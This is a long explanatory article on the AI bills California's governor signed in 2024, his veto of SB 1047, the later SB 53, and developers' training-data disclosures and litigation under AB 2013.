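# The AI bills Governor Newsom signed in September 2024 and his veto of SB 1047

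## What Newsom signed and what he vetoed

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed about eighteen bills on artificial intelligence (AI) and vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The signed bills deal with narrower matters, such as faked election videos, health insurers' use of AI and the data that developers train their systems on. California's decisions have influence elsewhere because so much of the industry works there. Newsom (2024) counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state.

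Newsom and many commentators cited the signed bills as evidence that, in vetoing SB 1047, he rejected one kind of regulation, not all regulation. Critics answered that the signed bills were minor or addressed other risks. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know what each bill requires and who must comply.

### How the bills reached the governor

California bills are labeled AB if they start in the Assembly and SB if they start in the Senate. Once both houses pass a bill, the governor can sign or veto it. *BILLS (AB/SB)*, from the California Department of General Services, explains that a bill becomes law without a signature if the governor doesn't act by the deadline, so Newsom had to veto SB 1047 to stop it. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, though CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers state government, notes that this rarely happens.

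In 2024 the Legislature had until 31 August to pass bills and Newsom had until 30 September to act on them, according to the California State Assembly calendar. The Legislature passed nearly 1,000 bills in the session's final days, and Newsom vetoed about 18% of them.

Counts of how many of these bills concerned AI differ. On 17 September Newsom spoke at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. Lazzaro (2024), in *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills as state leads the charge*, reported that Newsom had signed five AI bills that week and said 38 were still waiting. *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*, a San Francisco Chronicle article that Government Technology also ran, gives the figure as around three dozen. The legislative tracking firm MultiState had found only about two dozen in total. Newsom's figure probably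 included bills that mention AI only in passing, since trackers and the governor's office name 24 AI bills as signed or vetoed that month.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August and the Senate a day later, and it reached Newsom on 9 September.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on additional data, also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds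 every year, while the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation. The Chronicle described the bill's targets as AI programs "of a kind that mostly don't exist yet".

Before training began, SB 1047 would have required a developer to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the means to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would then have had to follow the protocol and publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.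 The bill would also have required a yearly outside audit from 2026, a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and a report to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident.

Critical harm had a high floor. It covered

- the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties;
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, carried out by a model or on its precise instructions, that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
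- damage on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other threats to public safety of comparable gravity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to keep a model from posing an unreasonable risk, not to guarantee that it was harmless. To decide whether a developer had met that standard, a court would have looked at the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it followed the plan, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how the plan compared with those of firms with similarly powerful models. That last factor would have tied the standard partly to industry practice, so one careful company could have raised the standard for the rest.

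SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue over any violation and seek damages or a court order. Developers who breached the safety duties could have been fined only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the computing cost of training the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the cost threshold. Wiener said the attorney general would only pursue catastrophic harms. That may have been a fair forecast, but the bill also allowed suits over lesser harms.

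The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The board would have approved the Government Operations Agency's thresholds, audit rules and guidance, but it would have had no role in clearing individual models for release. Other provisions would have protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and started planning for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

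### The signed bills

Newsom signed the September 2024 package in batches, starting with five bills on 17 September. Two of them protect performers, and he signed those at the Los Angeles headquarters of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. The other three concern election deepfakes (images, audio or video that software has made or altered so that they falsely appear authentic). He signed these on stage at Dreamforce, which he conceded was a bit of a "stunt", and called the day's bills "surgical". On 19 September he signed three more, covering sexual deepfakes and the labeling of AI content. He signed at least five on 28 September and the last four on 29 September, the day he vetoed SB 1047.

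The table lists all 18 bills named in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), the statement that accompanied the veto. Most of the dates come from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. CSET's date for AB 2885 doesn't match the date of any batch, and the governor's statement lists that bill only as "previously signed".

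| Subject | Bill | Signed | What it requires, and of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | AB 2355 | 17 Sept. | Political committees must disclose when AI generated or substantially altered the content of an advertisement. |
| | AB 2655 | 17 Sept. | Platforms with at least a million California users must remove or label election deepfakes that people report, in set periods around an election. |
| | AB 2839 | 17 Sept. | Committees and others may not knowingly distribute deceptive AI-made election material in the 120 days before a vote (formerly 60). |
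| Sexual imagery | SB 926 | 19 Sept. | Makes it a crime for anyone to create and distribute a realistic fake sexual image of an identifiable person that causes that person serious distress. |
| | SB 981 | 19 Sept. | Social media platforms must let people report sexual deepfakes of themselves, and must remove confirmed ones. |
| | AB 1831 | 29 Sept. | Extends the child pornography laws, which bind everyone, to AI-generated and digitally altered material. |
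| | SB 1381 | 29 Sept. | Makes the same extension as AB 1831. |
| Performers' likenesses | AB 1836 | 17 Sept. | Producers and distributors need consent to use a digital replica of a dead performer in a film or recording. |
| | AB 2602 | 17 Sept. | Those who hire performers cannot enforce a contract term on digital replicas if it is vague about their use and the performer had no lawyer or union. |
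| Transparency | SB 942 | 19 Sept. | Developers of widely used generative AI must mark its output as AI-made and offer a tool that detects the mark. |
| | AB 2013 | 28 Sept. | Developers of generative AI must post information about their training data. |
| Health care | AB 3030 | 28 Sept. | Health care providers must tell patients when generative AI produced a message about their clinical information. |
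| | SB 1120 | 28 Sept. | Insurers that use AI to review treatment requests must rely on the patient's own clinical history and may not let AI supplant the provider's decision. |
| Privacy and definitions | AB 1008 | 28 Sept. | Businesses under the state's consumer privacy act must treat personal information inside AI systems as covered. |
| | AB 2885 | 24 Sept. (CSET) | Gives state law a single definition of AI, with no duty of its own. |
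| Schools | SB 1288 | 28 Sept. | The state schools superintendent must convene a working group on AI in education. |
| | AB 2876 | 29 Sept. | The state's curriculum commission must consider adding AI literacy to the curriculum. |
| State government | SB 896 | 29 Sept. | State agencies must disclose their use of generative AI in communications, and the emergency services office must assess AI threats to infrastructure. |

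AB 2839 took effect the day Newsom signed it, because legislators had passed it as an urgency measure with that November's election in mind. Most of the other bills took effect on 1 January 2025 or later.

### Why the count varies

Newsom's office announced "17 bills" but listed 18 in the same statement, without explaining the difference. It may have counted AB 1831 and SB 1381 as one bill, since the list describes them in identical words. The veto message mentions only "over a dozen" bills, which fits either count.

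Most outside lists also count 18 bills, but they differ from the governor's in which bills they include. CSET's table and the National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law* (2024) both omit SB 1381 and include AB 2905, a bill absent from the governor's list that requires telemarketers to disclose synthetic voices in their calls. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* also includes AB 2905 but omits AB 1008. Together, the lists name 19 bills. The discrepancy doesn't matter much for the argument over the veto, since none of the disputed bills resembles SB 1047.

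### Whom the bills bind

Half of the governor's 18 bills apply to people and organizations that use AI or distribute what it produces: campaign committees, film producers, those who hire performers, insurers, health care providers, and anyone who makes illegal sexual images. Two apply to online platforms (AB 2655 and SB 981). Three assign tasks to state bodies (SB 896, AB 2876 and SB 1288), and AB 2885 only provides a definition.

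Only two of the 18 signed bills, AB 2013 and SB 942, apply specifically to developers of AI systems, the group SB 1047 was mainly about. MultiState counted only AB 2013 and classed SB 942 as a deepfake bill, although its own summary puts the duty on providers of generative AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* treats both as rules for developers, which seems the better reading. AB 1008 is arguably a third. It applies to businesses in general, but CSET warns that it may force developers to rework a system each time somebody asks them to delete personal information from it. None of the 18 requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities or hold back one that fails.

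MultiState described SB 1047 as model-based regulation and the signed bills as use-based. SB 1047's rules would have applied to a model because of its size and cost, regardless of how it was used. The signed bills, in MultiState's account, applied to particular uses of AI or to conduct that was already illegal without it. AB 3030, for instance, covers a clinic's use of generative AI to write to a patient about test results, but not its use of the same model to draft the staff newsletter. SB 1047 would have treated the model the same way in both cases. AB 2013 and SB 942 fit these categories less neatly. They apply to developers regardless of how customers use the product, but they require disclosure, and neither relies on a threshold for computing power or cost.

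MultiState lists four other AI bills that Newsom vetoed that season, all of which regulated particular uses of the technology. SB 892 would have barred state agencies from using automated decision tools until the state set purchasing standards for them, and SB 1220 would have stopped state and local agencies from contracting with call centers that replace workers with AI. AB 2286 would have restricted the testing of self-driving trucks, and AB 3061 would have required autonomous-vehicle companies to report more data. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a model-based law that CSET calls a pared-down version of SB 1047. Like SB 1047, it covers developers based on the computing power they use, but it mainly requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

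## Did the signed bills show that the veto was selective?

### Newsom's case

Newsom contrasted the signed bills with SB 1047 twelve days before he vetoed it. At Dreamforce on 17 September, he called the bills he signed that day "surgical" and suggested that SB 1047 might have a "chilling" effect on the industry. He was thinking partly of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and modify, according to the Chronicle's report in Government Technology. He also asked which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. His worry was partly commercial, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), which quotes him as saying: "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that."

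California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, drew the contrast between demonstrable and hypothetical risks before Newsom did. In a letter of 15 August quoted by Roll Call, they objected that SB 1047 dealt with "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected "demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes. Seven of the 18 bills Newsom signed concern election material or sexual imagery, so the package fits the letter's priorities closely.

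In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether to regulate a model based on what it took to train or the actual risk it posed. He thought size was a poor guide to risk. Small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and a law that covered only the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that SB 1047 would have applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

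Newsom nevertheless agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. He thought a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress didn't act. But he wanted such rules to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how AI systems and their abilities are developing. He presented the bills he had signed, which regulated "specific, known risks", as the product of such work.

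In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms can be consistent, because a size threshold can miss a small model built for biology and still cover a large one that mostly answers customers' emails.

The emphasis on "known" risks is harder to reconcile with the rest of the message. No catastrophe of the kind SB 1047 addressed has happened yet, so a state that regulated only known risks would have to wait for one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the experts Newsom appointed to study the question, argued that evidence includes modeling, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed harm. It pointed out that people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do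 without watching one explode.

Drawing on an international scientific review, Bommasani and colleagues described the evidence of harm as established for scams, sexual deepfakes, child abuse imagery, bias and privacy violations, and as unclear but growing for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control over AI. Many of the signed bills deal with the first group, while SB 1047 dealt with the second. Newsom's description of the two groups was therefore fair, but it doesn't follow that action on the second could wait.

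### How his office presented the veto

The Office of the Governor of California opened its press statement that day with a group of experts who would help the state develop "guardrails" for generative AI, and with an order to state agencies to expand their assessments of catastrophic risk. It mentioned the veto in half a sentence, then described the 17 signed bills as the most comprehensive package of its kind in the country. It gave the veto a separate paragraph only after quoting the experts and describing SB 896. In that paragraph, the office called SB 1047 "one of several" generative AI bills that the Legislature had considered that year.

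SB 896 is the signed bill closest in subject to SB 1047. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess AI threats to infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. The office was already working with frontier model companies on risks to the energy system, and Newsom told it to examine water systems in the coming year and communications after that. But SB 896 puts no safety duty on the companies.

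Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the expert group. Newsom asked them to analyze frontier models and their risks, and promised to work with the Legislature on the matter in its next session. On catastrophic risk, he was offering a study and a promise, so critics had some reason to withhold judgment until he acted on them.

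### Support for Newsom's account

Some news coverage largely accepted Newsom's account. KQED's *California Blinks*, for instance, reported that Newsom had made clear he was "not averse" to regulating AI companies. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology policy think tank, welcomed the veto. Like Newsom, he preferred targeted laws to broad rules for the underlying technology. He considered laws of the kind Newsom had signed, such as those on deepfakes and digital likenesses, more appropriate and effective. But he disagreed with Newsom about who should write them. He called a California-only approach "misguided" and wanted Congress to block further state laws on AI.

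Dee Dee Myers, who ran the governor's business and economic development office, rejected the suggestion that Newsom was slow to regulate. In the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, she said that nobody else in the country would say California had failed to regulate: "That's not our brand." Myers worked for Newsom, so her opinion is weak evidence by itself. SB 976, which he signed in 2024 to limit "addictive feeds" for children on social media, is stronger evidence. Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, trade groups that represent large technology companies, opposed the bill.

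Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, took Newsom's promise of more regulation seriously and was alarmed by it. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he warned that readers who got their news from X would think Newsom had given up on regulating AI, when he had just signed 17 other bills and said he wanted to do more. Ball feared that this would mean rules and paperwork for every use of AI. He said that would-be state contractors already had to document all their uses of generative AI because of an executive order from Newsom. He suggested that safety advocates instead break SB 1047 into smaller pieces and try again with, say, transparency rules or whistleblower protections.

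Ball did not fully trust Newsom and guessed that he had timed the veto to coincide with a San Francisco 49ers game, when few people would notice it.

### The vetoes the statement left out

In Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It*, Justin Kloczko named four other vetoed technology bills that Newsom's press statement didn't mention. Two were the self-driving vehicle bills, AB 3061 and AB 2286. AB 2286 would have required a human safety driver in heavy trucks. AB 1949 would have required a parent's consent before a business sold or shared the data of a child under 13, and would have let older minors decide for themselves whether to opt in. AB 3048 would have let people set their privacy preferences once, in their web browser, instead of with each business.

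TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon, opposed all four bills and SB 1047. Kloczko concluded that Newsom had joined the industry's side. (He also listed Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, among SB 1047's opponents, although Bloomberg reported that it had voiced support short of a full endorsement.)

Newsom had given reasons for at least two of these vetoes. He rejected the browser bill, saying most browsers already offered such a setting or accepted a plug-in that did the same job. Kloczko replied that Chrome, Safari and Edge, which together have nearly 90% of the market, offered no universal opt-out. Newsom cited draft state regulations when he vetoed the truck bill, but Kloczko considered them weaker than the bill. The Los Angeles Times reported that Newsom also said he had proposed amendments without success.

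Two of the four bills concern data privacy in general, so they are weak evidence of Newsom's attitude to AI. The vehicle bills are better evidence for Kloczko's argument. Both would have regulated a particular use of AI, the approach Newsom said he preferred, and he vetoed them anyway. Those vetoes leave open whether he rejected SB 1047 because of the kind of law it was or because, like the vehicle bills, it would have imposed costs on companies that objected.

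Newsom vetoed five of that month's 24 known AI bills, or 21%, close to his overall rate of about 18%, so he doesn't appear to have been especially hostile to AI bills. But this count gives a bill on AI in the school curriculum the same weight as SB 1047, so it can't settle whether he signed the bills that mattered. His signing of SB 976 is evidence that industry opposition alone didn't guarantee a veto.

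### Whether Newsom meant what he said

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the bill, went through the veto message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He didn't believe Newsom's main stated reason for the veto, which was that the bill left smaller models alone. He argued that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill that also covered them. Less than two weeks before the veto, Newsom had worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. Mowshowitz quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who called Newsom a servant of lobbyists with no principles on AI and predicted that "if there were a more comprehensive bill he'd veto that one too".

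Some circumstantial evidence supports them. Wiener said that the governor's office never raised its objections while legislators could still amend the bill. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall, and Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying the state on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, according to the Los Angeles Times. Newsom said that a decision on such a bill could depend on "who the last person on the call was".

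None of this proves that lobbying decided the veto. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested to KQED that officials who lacked the technical knowledge to predict the bill's effects may simply have heard many warnings from industry and chosen what looked safer.

On another reading of the message, Newsom didn't want a larger SB 1047 at all. If he wanted rules for risky uses of AI instead of rules for large models, he could consistently object to the size threshold and still worry about burdening small developers. Mowshowitz accepted that this position was coherent but thought it mistaken. Use-based rules would apply to anyone who deploys AI, including the small firms and academics whom SB 1047 exempted. He also thought such rules would not prevent a catastrophe, because a developer that has released a powerful model has little control over what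 people do with it, and none if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). He denied that SB 1047 regulated "basic functions", arguing that it dealt with whether a model was safe to release and did not restrict what people used it for afterwards.

Mowshowitz looked for signs that investors shared the fear of a chilling effect and found none. On 17 September, SB 1047's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46% to 20%, but the share prices of the large AI companies barely moved, either then or after the veto. This is decent evidence that investors didn't expect the bill to hurt the largest firms much. It is weaker evidence about startups and open-source developers, since most of them have no traded shares.

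The critics are probably right that a broader bill would not have won Newsom over. He raised concerns about innovation both at Dreamforce and in the veto message, and a broader bill would have added to them. Piper's further claim, that he had no principles on the subject, went beyond the evidence.

### Too little regulation, or too much

Wiener's main objection, which didn't depend on Newsom's motives, was that the veto left companies trying to build an extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers. Taken literally, that was too strong, because AB 2013 and SB 942 bind AI developers, as do general laws on negligence and consumer protection. But Wiener was talking about catastrophic harm, and he was largely right that the signed bills didn't address it, since none of them requires safety testing. Newsom could cite the bills as proof that he was willing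 to regulate AI, but they didn't serve SB 1047's purpose of preventing catastrophic harm, and more bills like them wouldn't have either.

A year later, R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* made the opposite complaint, warning that the many smaller laws Newsom had signed could together kill AI innovation "by a thousand cuts". R Street, a free-market think tank, had opposed SB 1047. Its *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* had called the bill a "needless step backward". Some people who wanted the veto thus later saw Newsom as a heavy regulator, which gives some support to his own account of himself.

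R Street's account is limited evidence about the 2024 package, though, because the laws it singled out date from 2025. They include SB 243, on children's use of chatbots, and SB 53. R Street also overstated SB 53 by claiming that it gives state agencies broad authority to decide whether new AI products are safe. The law's text gives them no power to approve or block a product.

### SB 53 as a test

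Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and release summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

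Newsom's signing of SB 53 showed that he would not veto every frontier model law. He signed it even though Meta and OpenAI were among its most vocal opponents, as Industry Insider reported. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of both bills, had blamed the SB 1047 veto on the technology industry's power. Her group announced the signing of SB 53 in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025). Piper had predicted only that Newsom would veto a bill more comprehensive than SB 1047. That prediction remains untested because SB 53 is less comprehensive.

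The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill lacks SB 1047's ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, its shutdown requirement and its Board of Frontier Models. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits from 2030 and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

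Still, SB 53 keeps much of what SB 1047's supporters valued. Mowshowitz had described the main effect of SB 1047 as making developers write, publish and follow a safety plan of their own choosing, and SB 53 now requires this of large developers. If Mowshowitz was right, Newsom signed the most important part of SB 1047 a year after vetoing it. SB 53 omits the legal duty to take reasonable care, along with the audits and larger fines that would have backed it up.

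The evidence had also changed. Bommasani and colleagues described rapid progress since the veto and growing signs that AI could help novices make weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI said its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Newsom had asked for evidence of this sort. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the experts' report a "roadmap" for regulating frontier AI. His signing SB 53 is equally consistent with the view that he was waiting for better evidence and the view that he would accept only a bill that cost the industry little.

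SB 53's threshold is awkward for Newsom on either view. It is the same computing threshold as SB 1047's, and it also applies regardless of where or how anyone uses the model. For the heavier duties, SB 53 replaces SB 1047's test of training cost with a test of company revenue, which is even less closely related to the risk a model poses. Legislators conceded in the bill's text that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. Newsom had made nearly the same objection to SB 1047, but he didn't address it in his signing message for SB 53.

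Newsom's experts had been more favorable to thresholds than he was. Bommasani and colleagues called them "often imperfect but necessary", and Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) noted that they thought training compute might be the "most attractive option". But they cautioned against thresholds based on traits of the developer, such as its number of employees, because these might miss important companies. The Institute for Law & AI also preferred compute, combined with other measures, to developer-level tests. SB 53's revenue test goes partly against this advice, since a company with little revenue and a very powerful model does not have to publish a safety plan.

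SB 53 is also harder to adapt than SB 1047 would have been, though Newsom had called adaptability "critical". Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends new definitions each year from 2027, but the Legislature must pass a law to adopt them, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the thresholds itself. The best defense of Newsom's consistency is that a crude threshold matters less when the duties attached to it are light. A developer whose large model turns out to be harmless loses little by publishing a safety plan, but SB 1047 would also have required yearly audits. That defense doesn't address the dangerous small models that Newsom said a size threshold would miss.

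## What the training-data and content-detection laws require

AB 2013, the training-data law, and SB 942, the content-detection law, are the signed bills most likely to put real duties on AI developers. AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and SB 942 on 2 August 2026.

### Whom AB 2013 covers

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites before they make a system available to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. It applies to systems released since 1 January 2022.

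A developer is any person, company, or state or local agency that designs, codes, produces or "substantially modifies" an AI system for the public to use. A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it, and the definition includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning. Each substantial modification requires its own documentation. These rules apply regardless of computing power, cost, revenue or number of users.

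The narrow exemptions cover systems whose only purpose is security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft in the national airspace, and defense or national security systems available only to a federal entity. The law also does not cover a tool that a company offers only to its affiliates or that a hospital offers only to its medical staff, because neither group counts as "members of the public".

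Suppose a five-person firm downloads an open model, fine-tunes it for $5,000 on a few thousand letters about tenancy disputes, and offers the result free to renters in California. If the fine-tuning makes the model noticeably better at such letters, the firm is a developer under AB 2013 and must post a summary of its training data. SB 1047 would not have covered the firm, because that bill set a $10 million minimum for spending on fine-tuning.

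It is less clear what the firm would have to write. AB 2013 refers first to data "used by the developer to train" the system, which here means the letters. It then requires a summary of the datasets used in the system's "development", which might include everything the original developer trained on. The firm may be unable to find that out. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised the same discrepancy when it sued over the law. The judge said he would need more evidence to resolve it, according to excerpts from his order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

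The law firm Goodwin (2026) has warned companies to check whether AB 2013 covers them if they materially modify other developers' models. Some companies that don't develop frontier models have already posted disclosures, including the writing-software company QuillBot, which published *AI Models and Training Data*.

AB 2013 therefore covers many more developers than SB 1047 would have, but it applies later in a model's life. A company that trained a powerful model and used it only internally would have no duty to the public under AB 2013, whereas SB 1047's duties would have begun before training. AB 2013's breadth also seems inconsistent with Newsom's worry about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers, since it covers even the smallest of them and he signed it eleven days after voicing that worry. The best defense of his decision is that AB 2013 requires so little of these developers.

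### What developers have posted

AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" that covers at least twelve topics. The table sets those topics beside OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a page of fewer than 300 words that covers all the company's public systems at once. (A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word, and aggregate consumer information is data about groups of consumers that doesn't identify individuals.)

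| What the summary must cover | What OpenAI posted |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. It names no dataset or owner. |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help its systems "better understand human language and the world". |
| Number of data points (ranges allowed) | "Trillions of tokens" |
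| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain | Some "may be protected by copyright" and some is in the public domain. |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | It gets some data through partners, on terms it does not describe. |
| Whether they include personal information | Some may. |
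| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Some may. |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| When the developer collected the data | Since about 2018, and still collecting |
| When it first used the datasets | 2021 |
| Whether it used synthetic (artificially generated) data | Yes |

OpenAI addresses nearly every topic but discloses little that an informed reader wouldn't have guessed. The most concrete items are the dates and the admission about synthetic data. Even the 2021 date is puzzling, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The company may mean only the systems AB 2013 covers, those released since 2022. The page does not distinguish between models, so nobody can use it to compare two OpenAI products.

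Other developers have been similarly brief. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) described the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and well short of dataset-specific detail. Goodwin expected many other companies to model their disclosures on these two. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the statute item by item, which makes it easier to check, but lists only "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets" under "sources and owners".

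xAI's disclosure is no more specific, to judge from the account by the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. It too names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Popular AI considered what an illustrator could learn about whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, had trained on her drawings. At best, a summary under AB 2013 might give her a dataset and a range of dates to investigate, since the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

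European Union rules have produced somewhat more information. The EU's AI Act requires a summary of each general-purpose model's training content, on a standard template. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only that model and its later releases. xAI reported in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) that it had trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Maynard found in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the template's questions about sources reveal real differences between companies, but that its size bands often group very different models together.

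California might be able to demand more detail than it has received so far. AB 2013 does not define "high-level", and it has no penalty clause. According to Popular AI, an Assembly committee expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which lets public prosecutors sue businesses over unlawful practices, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosures. In January 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) called the law modest on its face and noted that the state had not yet enforced it.

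### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The next day it posted its own limited disclosure, which it said gave away no trade secrets.

The company made three constitutional claims.

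- **Compelled speech.** The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it.
- **Vagueness.** AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of topics is open-ended, so xAI argued that a developer cannot know when it has complied.
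- **Taking of property.** The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation. xAI argued that its choice of data is a trade secret and that publishing it would destroy its value. As Goodwin reported, xAI applied this to the number of tokens it uses, the types of data, their purpose, and any source more specific than "the Internet writ large".

The last claim depends on whether a high-level summary would reveal anything secret. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, assumed that xAI has valuable secrets about how to choose and filter data but doubted that AB 2013 requires it to publish them. xAI's European summary supports that doubt, at least for the token count, because it gives the figure as a broad range and AB 2013 also accepts "general ranges".

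California replied that the summaries are commercial speech, which is roughly speech about a product to people who might buy or use it. The government has more freedom to regulate this kind of speech. California also argued that xAI had no standing to sue because it faced no real threat.

Federal district judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026, though he found that the company had standing. PPC Land (2026) explained that xAI had complied only in part, clearly did not want to disclose more, and had no assurance from the state that it wouldn't enforce the law. The day before the ruling, Weld (2026) reported in *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* that xAI had complained that California had not properly told the court whether it planned to enforce the law.

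Bernal found that xAI's taking claim relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not alleged that its own were unique or unusual in size, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

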